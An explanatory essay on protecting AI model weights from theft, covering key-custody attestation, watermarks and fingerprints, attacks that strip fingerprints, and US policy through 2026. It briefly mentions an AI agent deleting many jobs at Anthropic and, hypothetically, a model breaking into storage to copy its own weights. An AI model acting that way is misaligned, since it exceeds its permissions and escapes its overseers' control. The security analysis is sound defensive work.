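The manifest identifies a set of weights and specifies the conditions for decrypting them, such as which versions of the serving software may do so and what evidence the hardware must supply. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign the manifest. It can also link to the model's OMS signature, so that a customer can check where the weights came from as well as who may use them.

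The weights stay encrypted until the customer's server passes attestation against these conditions and receives the key. The key service uses a fixed copy of the manifest, so a customer cannot submit a more lenient one with valid signatures of its own. Letting the customer act as custodian seems unwise, since a customer that controlled the key service might release the key to itself.

WCM also requires the server to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop answering requests and erase the key. With daily renewal, a customer could keep using the model for up to a day after the builder withdraws access. Renewal every five minutes would cut that to five minutes, but any key service outage longer than that would shut down honest customers too.

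The Agentic AI Foundation article includes a small demonstration in which a program released a key to a server that reported approved software and withheld it from one that reported a modified version. But the attestation was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the program neither loaded weights nor ran an enclave. All 91 cases in the public test suite passed, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, so the result shows that the program follows its own rules, not that the hardware is secure. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies, but this is the company's own test.

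OPAQUE's chief platform officer concedes that approved software is not necessarily safe. If the builder approves a serving program that can export the weights, the customer can export them and WCM will not prevent it. He also notes that the Python code alone cannot guarantee that a real server has wiped the key from its memory.

A more serious limit is that an attacker who has extracted the hardware's key can produce valid signatures that look the same as those from genuine hardware. TEE.fail demonstrated this kind of key extraction. OPAQUE acknowledges this research and does not claim to have solved the problem. The problem is particularly awkward for WCM because the customer, whom the builder is worried about, often has physical control of the machines.

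Despite its name, WCM mostly sets out who may decrypt the weights in future. The history of who has decrypted them has to come from the key service's log, which would show only which servers received the key, not what someone did with the weights after breaking into one of those servers.

### Thieves do not fill in logs

Even if a developer signed every model and logged every authorised copy, a spy with an administrator's password might still steal the weights. A rule that required only signatures and custody records would therefore leave the weights about as easy to steal as before.

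CoSAI overstates the benefits of signing when it includes intellectual property protection. It argues that signatures help detect unauthorised distribution, but its example is a company that publishes a model and falsely claims that another company made it. A thief who wants to use a stolen model in secret will not publish it.

Checking signatures closes one route to theft. Some model files can run code as they load, so an attacker who replaces such a file might take control of the server that loads it and then reach other weights from there. A server that checks the signature first would refuse the file, and the same check guards against sabotage.

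A custody record can help detect a theft if the developer compares it with data the thief does not control. If the storage system sent out 810 gigabytes at two in the morning and the custody record shows no approved copy at that time, the missing entry is a warning. Without the record, the security team would have to find out whether the transfer was routine, and might assume that it was.

Counting the copies is less effective. A count can reveal that a drive is missing, or that a test cluster still has a file recorded as deleted. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the count still matches the records. A search for the model's hash would also miss a copy that the thief had compressed or encrypted.

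Records are probably most useful after something has gone wrong. When an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs at Anthropic, the company could not confirm what the agent had been trying to do, because it had no record. If a model file leaked and the thief had not changed it, investigators could hash the file to find out which version it was. The custody record would show who had held that version. If six of the developer's 40 model copies were of that version, investigators would have six places to start. The hash could not narrow the search further, because the six copies would be identical.

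## The Miqu leak and the marking of weights

In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to the files on the message board 4chan the same day. Early testers found it at least as good as Mistral's best published model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that the model was his company's, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

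Dataconomy (2024) reported that Mensch blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He described the leaked copy as a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Quantising a model means rounding its weights to save space.

The case shows that a developer watermarked a model and identified the source of a leak, but not that the watermark led to the source. Mensch did not say whether it did, what kind of mark it was, or whether each customer's copy had a different one. Mistral may have found the source in some other way, for example because the customer admitted it. On *Might consider attribution*, a discussion page attached to the leaked model, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given some partners a quantised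 copy. The page contains no explanation from Mistral.

### Three ways to recognise a copy

Rounding the weights changes a file's hash, so investigators need a feature that survives such changes. There are three main kinds.

| Feature | What the developer does beforehand | What investigators need from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the weights | Shifts the weights in a secret pattern | The weights |
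| Secret prompt with a set reply | Trains the model to give the reply | Only answers to questions |
| Natural fingerprint | Nothing | Usually the weights, sometimes only answers |

For the second kind of mark, a developer might train one customer's copy to answer "harbour 41" when asked what colour Tuesday's ladder is, and another customer's copy to answer "violin 6". If a website later offers a suspiciously good model, the developer can ask it about the ladder without seeing its weights. The developer could check for a mark in the weights only if a court or the website's owner handed over the file.

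### Writing a mark into the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first method for marking weights. They worked with small networks that classify images, but the idea also applies to language models.

Training normally adjusts the weights to make one quantity, the error on the task, as small as possible. Uchida and colleagues added a second term:

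E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

Here w stands for the weights that carry the mark, E₀ is the ordinary error, and E_R measures how far the weights are from carrying the mark. The number λ sets how much the mark counts compared with the task, and was 0.01 in the main experiments.

The developer chooses the mark, a string of bits, and a secret table of random numbers with one row for each bit and one column for each weight. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight by the number in its column of that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Uchida and colleagues call this a projection.

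Suppose three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the secret row is 1.2, 0.4 and −0.9. The sum is 0.36 − 0.08 − 0.45 = −0.17, so the bit is 0. If the developer wants a 1, the extra term changes the weights during training until they reach, say, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4. The sum is then 0.48 − 0.04 − 0.36 = 0.08, and the bit is 1. To calculate E_R, the computer converts each sum to a number y between 0 and 1, then adds −log(y) for every bit that should be 1 and −log(1 − y) for every bit that should be 0. The total is close to zero only when the sums are well above zero for every bit that should be 1 and well below zero for every bit that should be 0.

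A large network can do its task about equally well with many different weight settings, so training can usually find one that also carries the mark. With a 256-bit mark, the network misclassified 7.97 per cent of test pictures, compared with 8.04 per cent without one. All 256 bits survived further training on other pictures. They also survived the deletion of the smallest 65 per cent of the weights in the marked layer, and deleting 80 per cent changed only two bits.

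The mark has to go in during training. When Uchida and colleagues altered a finished network directly, its error rose from 8.04 to 10.57 per cent before they could read every bit of the mark. Adding the mark in a second round of training worked much better, and they suggest using this method to give each recipient an individual mark. A developer with many customers would have to pay for a separate round for each.

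Someone else can also write a second mark over the first. In early tests this corrupted 30.9 per cent of the original bits in the smallest layer but only 0.4 per cent in the largest, which had four times as much room. Even the worst result would leave useful evidence, because about 177 of the 256 bits would still be right, and the chance of an unrelated network matching that many is less than one in a billion.

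### The chance of a false match

If a mark has 64 bits and an unrelated model has an independent 50% chance of matching each one, the chance that it matches all 64 is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion.

A copy that someone has rounded or retrained may have a few wrong bits in its mark, so investigators have to allow for errors. If they accept up to eight wrong bits out of 64, the chance of a false match rises to about one in 3.6 billion per comparison. The chance of at least one false match also rises with the number of comparisons. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million. A developer who checked the marks of 40 differently marked copies against every repository would make 116 million comparisons and have about a 3 per cent chance of at least one false match.

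Those are still good odds for the developer, and a longer mark would improve them. The calculation's assumptions are a bigger worry. One is that the developer fixed the mark and the secret table before seeing the suspect's weights. Someone who chooses the table afterwards can make almost any model yield almost any mark, and could use this to accuse an innocent competitor. The developer therefore needs proof of when the secrets existed, such as a digitally signed and dated hash of them held by an outsider. It should also test the mark on unrelated models to check the assumption that the bits behave like coin tosses.

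False claims are possible with natural fingerprints too. *SELF* (2025) examined two methods that compare how models process chosen inputs. REEF's results varied greatly with the inputs, so an accuser could pick inputs that made two models look related. For HuRef, the researchers designed inputs that made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B appear highly similar to Meta's Llama-2-7B, an unrelated model. Although *SELF* proposes a rival method, its demonstration is a good reason to let the accused or a neutral party help choose the inputs.

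Even a genuine match identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. The customer who received that copy may have leaked it, or an intruder may have stolen it from the customer. The developer may also have mixed up its records of who received which mark.

### How well fingerprints survive

A model's natural fingerprint can begin before training, when its weights are still random numbers. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that an untrained model already predicts some tokens more often than others. They fed 10,000 strings of random tokens to a model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With one set of starting weights, the model predicted the same next token for 6.35 per cent of the longest strings; with another set, its most common prediction was a different token, at 10.2 per cent. Traces of these biases persist through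 training and can distinguish two models that differ only in their starting weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) defines two models as related if they did not start from independent random weights. Its tests give a p-value, which is the chance of finding at least as much similarity between models that did start independently. The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, even where one model had undergone long fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

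Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that anyone can use. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes from chosen places in a model's files, instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes of a typical model with 7 billion weights, and compares the sample with known models. They tested it on models whose makers had documented the parent, and it identified the right parent for all 13 that counted towards the score, including fine-tuned models and one descended from a merger of several models. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

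The tool raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3 per cent, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the comparisons reuse the same few models. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge this, writing that the perfect score means "no errors at this scale". They set the tool to abstain in doubtful cases because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy.

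Rounding the weights barely affected the tool's ability to match a copy to its original. A copy of Mistral-7B rounded to about four bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, on a scale where 1 means identical, and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. At a similarity that high, however, the tool can't tell a rounded copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. It also failed to match a 48-layer model with the 32-layer original its makers had expanded.

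Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, can leave the parent models identifiable. Monarch-7B is a merger of three models in published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent. The tool, given a list of possible parents, estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent. However, it did not certify the model as a merger, because the merging method had added too much random noise. *FNF* (2026), which compares patterns of activity inside models rather than their weights, also traced the merged model Evollm-jp-7b to its origins.

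*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning clearly lowered the similarity measured by two methods that compare weights. Its own method, which follows how a model's calculation unfolds, still showed a nearly perfect match.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) implanted secret prompts in language models of several sizes. The prompts still worked after rounding, and most of the models kept them after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

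Investigators who can only query a suspect model, and who planted no secret prompt, have weaker evidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of two models and reports more than 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall. The test found at least four in five of the related pairs, but up to one in ten of the pairs it flagged were unrelated. The share of false matches would be higher in a search through thousands of models of which only a handful were related.

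Similar answers are also weaker evidence in principle. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) cites research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions. Models may resemble each other because they learned from the same data or the same teacher model.

### A thief who knows about the test

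Most of these experiments measured damage from changes made for other reasons, such as adapting a model to medical questions. A thief who expects the owner to check will try to defeat the test. The thief also controls the weights and the servers that answer the owner's questions, as *iSeal* (2025) points out, so the owner sees only the answers the thief allows.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes against such a thief. They assumed that he knows how the scheme works but not the owner's secret test questions, and that he wants the model to stay useful to paying customers. All the test questions failed to identify the model for eight of the schemes, and 94 and 65 per cent failed for the other two. Ordinary users would have noticed little difference in quality.

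Many of the schemes look for an exact reply that the model has memorised, which the thief can disrupt. Some use questions so unlike normal ones that a filter can catch them, and others leave a statistical pattern in ordinary answers, which the thief can learn and remove. The paper's summary describes all ten schemes as completely bypassed, which is too strong for the one at 65 per cent and may be too strong for the one at 94 per cent. If each question independently has a 6 per cent chance of working, an owner who asks 50 has a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work.

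*iSeal* describes a newer scheme that its designers say withstands such attacks within a theoretical limit. Designers of earlier schemes also called them robust, so it would be wise not to rely on this one until other researchers have tried to break it. The benchmark for *Stemma* (2026), another method of tracing a model's origin, consists of published models, including some that were fine-tuned, merged, rounded or distilled. It is a reasonable test of whether the method can detect a company's uncredited use of an open model, but not of whether it can catch a spy who alters a model to escape detection.

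An adversary has fewer options if the owner can inspect the weights. The adversary can still rearrange them without changing the model's answers, which defeats three of the four measurements in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool. The fourth is designed to withstand rearrangement, and a file that matches on that measurement alone would look suspicious.

### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to settle an accusation with a fingerprint. On 30 June, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model it said it had trained from scratch. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had publicly released that model, so the dispute was about honesty and credit rather than theft.

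Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many parallel blocks and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can make one by copying the blocks of an ordinary model several times and training the result further, a method called upcycling. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE this way.

The accusation rested on a simple measurement. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated how widely the numbers spread around their average in each layer's four attention matrices, the tables of weights that a model uses to relate words to one another. This gave four curves for each model, with one point per layer, and they compared the curves' shapes. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, where 1 would mean identical shapes. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored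 between 0.3 and 0.7.

Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known history. The curves of Llama-3.1-70B were almost unchanged after Nvidia fine-tuned it, and those of an older Qwen model remained similar after upcycling.

Two other pieces of evidence seemed to support the accusation. Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that the company had trained its model on other companies' foundations. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports that Huawei declined to comment on that claim.

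Huawei's research laboratory denied the main accusation. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and contained important innovations, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied*. It also said its developers had followed the licences of any open-source code they used. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

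The copyright line proves little, since Huawei acknowledged using other people's code, and a company can reuse code without reusing weights. The anonymous employee may be genuine, but outsiders can't check. The remaining evidence is the correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about it for days until someone showed it next to the scores of unrelated models.

HonestAGI's method has since done well in a wider test. Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on a benchmark of models with known relationships, each set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. HonestAGI's method detected 99.2 per cent of the related pairs, HuRef 94.3 per cent and REEF 63.4 per cent. Zhang and Goldstein's own method detected all of them.

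HonestAGI had less background data. Its twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show whether an unrelated pair would score 0.927 once in a hundred times or once in a million. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so the points on a curve are not independent, and two smooth curves can match by chance more easily than scattered points. Within the Qwen family, correlations ran from 0.4 to 0.9. If some of the high ones came from a shared training method rather than shared weights, a rival's model trained with a similar method might also score highly. In a study of other models, Cisco likewise lists shared architecture, data, teachers and training objectives as possible causes of similarity.

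Yoon and colleagues also wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct, which no correlation can show.

The fingerprint is still serious evidence of shared ancestry, and a general denial does not account for it. Huawei could have responded much better with checkpoints from early in training, or with signed training records of the kind that Tan and colleagues propose. Its reported statement offered neither. Outsiders could repeat the comparison because both models' weights were public. But a developer that suspected a closed competitor of using its stolen weights would first have to persuade a court or a trusted examiner to obtain the competitor's weights.

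### Marks after a theft

In the earlier example of a leaked model file, the hash matched six identical copies, so investigators had six places to start. If the developer had given each copy its own mark, investigators would probably have had only one. This works for internal copies as well as customers' copies, provided the developer adds the mark before anyone can reach the file. If a thief takes the unmarked original, investigators have only its natural fingerprint, which shows whose model it is but not where the copy came from.

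A mark may also deter people who know about it and have something to lose, such as an engineer who does not want to be sued, but this depends on the developer acting on what it finds. In the Miqu case, Mensch did not ask for the model's removal and joked that the poster "might consider attribution". He could be lenient because the model was old. Developers of a frontier model would presumably react differently, but by then they could not get the weights back. Users had already converted the Miqu files to a format suitable for further training, which the watermark did not prevent.

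Foreign intelligence officers have much less to fear from a lawsuit. A state that runs a stolen model only inside its own data centres gives investigators no file to examine and no one to question. A mark sends no signal, so the developer might never learn that the copy exists. If the thieves trained a new model on the stolen model's outputs and released only the new one, comparing weights would not reveal the connection, because the two models would not share weights.

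## US presidential orders, export rules and pledges on weight security

Marks embedded in weights do little against a foreign state that keeps a stolen model to itself, so the US government's main option is to get developers to protect the weights from theft. Since 2023 it has tried pledges, mandatory reporting and export controls, but by mid-2025 it was relying almost entirely on pledges.

### The 2023 pledges

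On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, made similar ones in September. In announcing the second round, the White House said the companies would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" and called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

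The pledge was to invest in security, so a company that did so and still lost its weights would have kept it. The full text of the July version more specifically committed the companies to give access only to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure" environment. Each company could decide what was appropriate. The pledge did not mention hardware enclaves, custody records or signatures, and the companies promised watermarks only for AI-generated content.

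The July commitments applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of the time. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering largely the same issues came into force. No such federal regulation has followed for weights, so the commitments presumably still stand, although the administration that obtained them has left office.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score how well the 16 companies that had signed by then kept their commitments. The average score was 52 per cent across all the commitments but only 17 per cent for weight security, on which 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had made public no evidence of protecting its weights. The company may still have protected them well, since it is reasonable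 to keep security measures private, but outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

### Reports on who holds the weights

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, replacing part of this trust with a legal duty. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights", "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights", and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.

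The order did not require a particular level of protection. A developer could have complied by reporting truthfully that it kept its weights on an ordinary server with one password. The reports might still have improved security, because officials would have learned which developer's weights were easiest to steal and could have pressed it to do better. By identifying who possessed the weights, the reports would also have given the government a crude custody record, though not necessarily one showing how many copies each organisation had or who had used them.

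Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

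which is a little over a third of the general threshold. The order therefore affected very few models at first, and a fixed threshold would have become less useful as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the historical rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed only an eighth as many two years later. It would then have fallen below the threshold with the same abilities. Biden had allowed for this by telling the department to update the threshold regularly.

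The order mentions two of the technical measures discussed earlier, but for other purposes. It lists "secure enclaves" among technologies for protecting privacy and defines watermarking as putting information into a model's outputs.

The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but did not finalize it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

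Biden signed a second order, number 14141, on 14 January 2025. It offered federal land to companies that wanted to build AI data centres. Companies that accepted would have had to follow security standards for property on the site, including model weights. This was a contract condition, so a company could avoid it by building on private land. Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

### The January 2025 export rule

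In its last week, the Biden administration also tried to restrict where weights could go. On 15 January 2025, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also added the weights of advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology.

The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send their weights to any other country, and the bureau would normally have refused. An exception covered companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories if the recipient met listed security conditions for storing the weights.

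Suppose a developer in California wanted to serve its newest model from a data centre in Dublin. Copying the weights there would have been an export, so the developer would have had to meet the conditions of the exception. Answering an Irish customer from a data centre in Virginia would not have exported the weights, because only the answer would have crossed the border.

The bureau did not restrict open weights, since US export law generally does not control information that anyone can obtain. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. This was sensible, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Each stronger open release could therefore exempt more closed models.

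This rule was probably the closest the federal government has come to a binding security standard for private developers' weights. Like any export control, it set no conditions for weights that stayed in the United States. A foreign spy who copied the weights would also have broken the rule, but a licence requirement is unlikely to deter spies.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

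The control on weights was still in the regulations at the end of 2025, long after the government had announced that it was rescinded and stopped enforcing it. Repeal requires a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the bureau had not yet published one. A company can reasonably plan on the basis of the announcement, but it should check the current regulations before sending weights abroad, because a policy of not enforcing a rule is easier to reverse than a repeal.

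The bureau also promised a replacement. The guidance it issued with the May announcement covered Chinese chips, the diversion of American chips and the use of American chips to train Chinese models. A January 2026 rule covered sales of certain advanced chips to China. None of these set storage conditions for weights.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. The first of its two recommendations relevant to weight security was that the defence and intelligence agencies, together with NIST, create technical standards for high-security AI data centres. These centres would have to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5.

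The standards were for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. They could still help protect commercial models, because a developer that builds one such centre learns how to build another, and because the government may want to run the same commercial models in these centres. But the plan did not recommend requiring private developers to follow the standards.

The second recommendation was for the defence, homeland security and commerce departments to help leading developers protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. Rosen called for similar help when she criticised OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan did not specify how much help developers would get or what they would have to do in return.

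The 2025 AI Action Plan is a strategy that directs officials and does not bind companies. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its first section makes it US policy "to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". That would cover stolen weights, but a statement of policy only guides officials. The order does not contain the words "weights", "enclave" or "signature", and none of the instructions that follow the policy statement requires a developer to protect its weights.

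Section 3 of Trump's order told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models within 60 days. The NSA would decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure one kind of danger directly, whereas Biden's order used the amount of computation as a proxy. The new approach should stay useful for longer, but a developer cannot tell from public information whether its model is covered, so it has to ask.

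Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That access must come with "appropriate" safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, as well as protection against insiders and limits on how officials use and disclose what they receive. This is the order's most specific security language on weights, and it covers how a model is handled during government access but not how the developer stores it before or after.

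The order does not specify what "access" means. If officials only send the model questions, this creates no new copy of the weights. The security conditions would matter far more if the developer handed over the files, because there would be another copy to protect, possibly on government networks of the kind that hackers are suspected of breaching with Artex.

Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order to set up a licence, but Congress could still create one. A rule on how developers store weights would not have to be a licence.

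Two other parts of the order affect weight security indirectly. Section 2 strengthens the government's own computer systems. Section 4 makes it a priority for the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. That priority would cover a hacker who used an AI agent to steal weights. An engineer who carried them out on a drive would fall outside it but would still be subject to ordinary laws against stealing trade secrets.

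Trump signed a separate memorandum on AI and national security the same month, replacing one Biden had issued. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes an offer to partner with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI against global threats, so participation is again optional.

The memorandum could complicate one way of protecting weights. It directs agencies to ensure that nobody can disable, without prior approval, an AI system that American troops depend on. But OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest requires a server to stop working when the model's builder lets the server's permission lapse. A developer that used such a scheme for a military customer would probably have to give the government control of the keys or agree not to withdraw permission without its consent.

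### A framework nobody can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to it at a White House meeting on 4 August. The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework, which was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

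The reported contents are more relevant to weights than the order itself. During the 30-day review, submitted models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees would face limits on using the models. If this is accurate, companies have agreed to something like an isolated zone and a custody record for their newest models. But the reports do not make clear whether the requirement covers the weight files or only use of the model, who runs the environment, or whether anyone checks the logs.

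Even a strict version would leave a gap, because the weights are the same after the review as before it. If a developer can then move them back to its ordinary servers, a thief can wait and steal them there. Thirty days of strong protection would still be worth having for an unreleased model that few people know about, but a released model may stay in service for a year or more.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which is reasonable as far as theft is concerned. But Nolan points out that this also excludes the strong Chinese open models that most worry US officials. She found that two of the reported criteria for covered models, "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", were not clearly defined.

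Critics who otherwise disagree have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" conducted in secret. The arrangement may be less voluntary than the word suggests, since a company that wants government contracts or fears official displeasure may feel unable to refuse.

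There is a case for keeping some details secret, but not for withholding the whole document. A published list of where a model's weights are stored and how they are guarded would help a thief. But NIST publishes its catalogue of security controls, and Anthropic has published a list of its main protections for weights, without revealing how to defeat them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

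1. internal controls that monitor the models;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord's last three layers check the first, so whether the Accord protects weights depends on what the first layer covers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first layer, which requires companies to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". Alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. It also requires companies to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in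 unintended ways".

This clause concerns the effects a model might have on the world rather than theft of the model. "Cybersecurity" seems to refer to the model's hacking ability, not the company's defences. As reported, none of the four layers requires weights to be protected from theft, and none mentions enclaves, custody records or signatures.

A partial exception is a model that breaks into its developer's storage and copies its own weights elsewhere. The first layer would cover this because the model would be accessing technical systems in an unintended way. Some defences, such as blocking outbound traffic by default, work against both models and human thieves. A company could therefore improve its weight security while carrying out the Accord, but it could also satisfy the clause by watching its models closely without adding any protection against spies.

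The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
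| A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal rather than a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

In the fourth commitment, the White House described "minimum internal standards for internal controls". These are the companies' own standards, so the six companies could write six different ones. The controls are meant to monitor alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The quoted wording does not require the standards to cover the theft of weights, so it does not provide the minimum standard that weight security lacks.

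A company could include weight security anyway. Anthropic already has ten controls for its weights and could add them to its standard with little effort. The roadmaps due by 31 December should be the first sign of whether any company intends to do this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, so they could add weight security later.

The task force may also take up weight security. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so it should finish around 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". "Control" could include securing the weights, or refer only to making models follow instructions.

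One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as saying they will not tolerate "delayed notification". A theft of weights would presumably count as a breach. Prompt warning could help officials trace the thief and alert other developers, but companies can report only the thefts they notice. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

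### Promises or rules

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms similarly.

The administration's main argument is that fixed rules become obsolete. Scott Kupor, another of the task force's vice chairs, said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that the worst approach would be to regulate on the basis of "a static set of knowledge". Weight security offers good examples of this problem. If a law passed in early 2025 had required attestation from a standard Intel or AMD server chip, it would have looked much weaker by October, when TEE.fail showed how to forge that attestation. A developer that had spent its budget on compliance might have had little left for a better defence.

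The risk that rules will go out of date is an argument only against writing particular products into law. Congress could instead require developers to withstand a certain class of attacker and let an agency update the list of acceptable measures. Biden's order handled its computing threshold the same way. Updating can fail because it takes staff, expertise and political will, but a promise with no stated content avoids going out of date only because it contains nothing to update.

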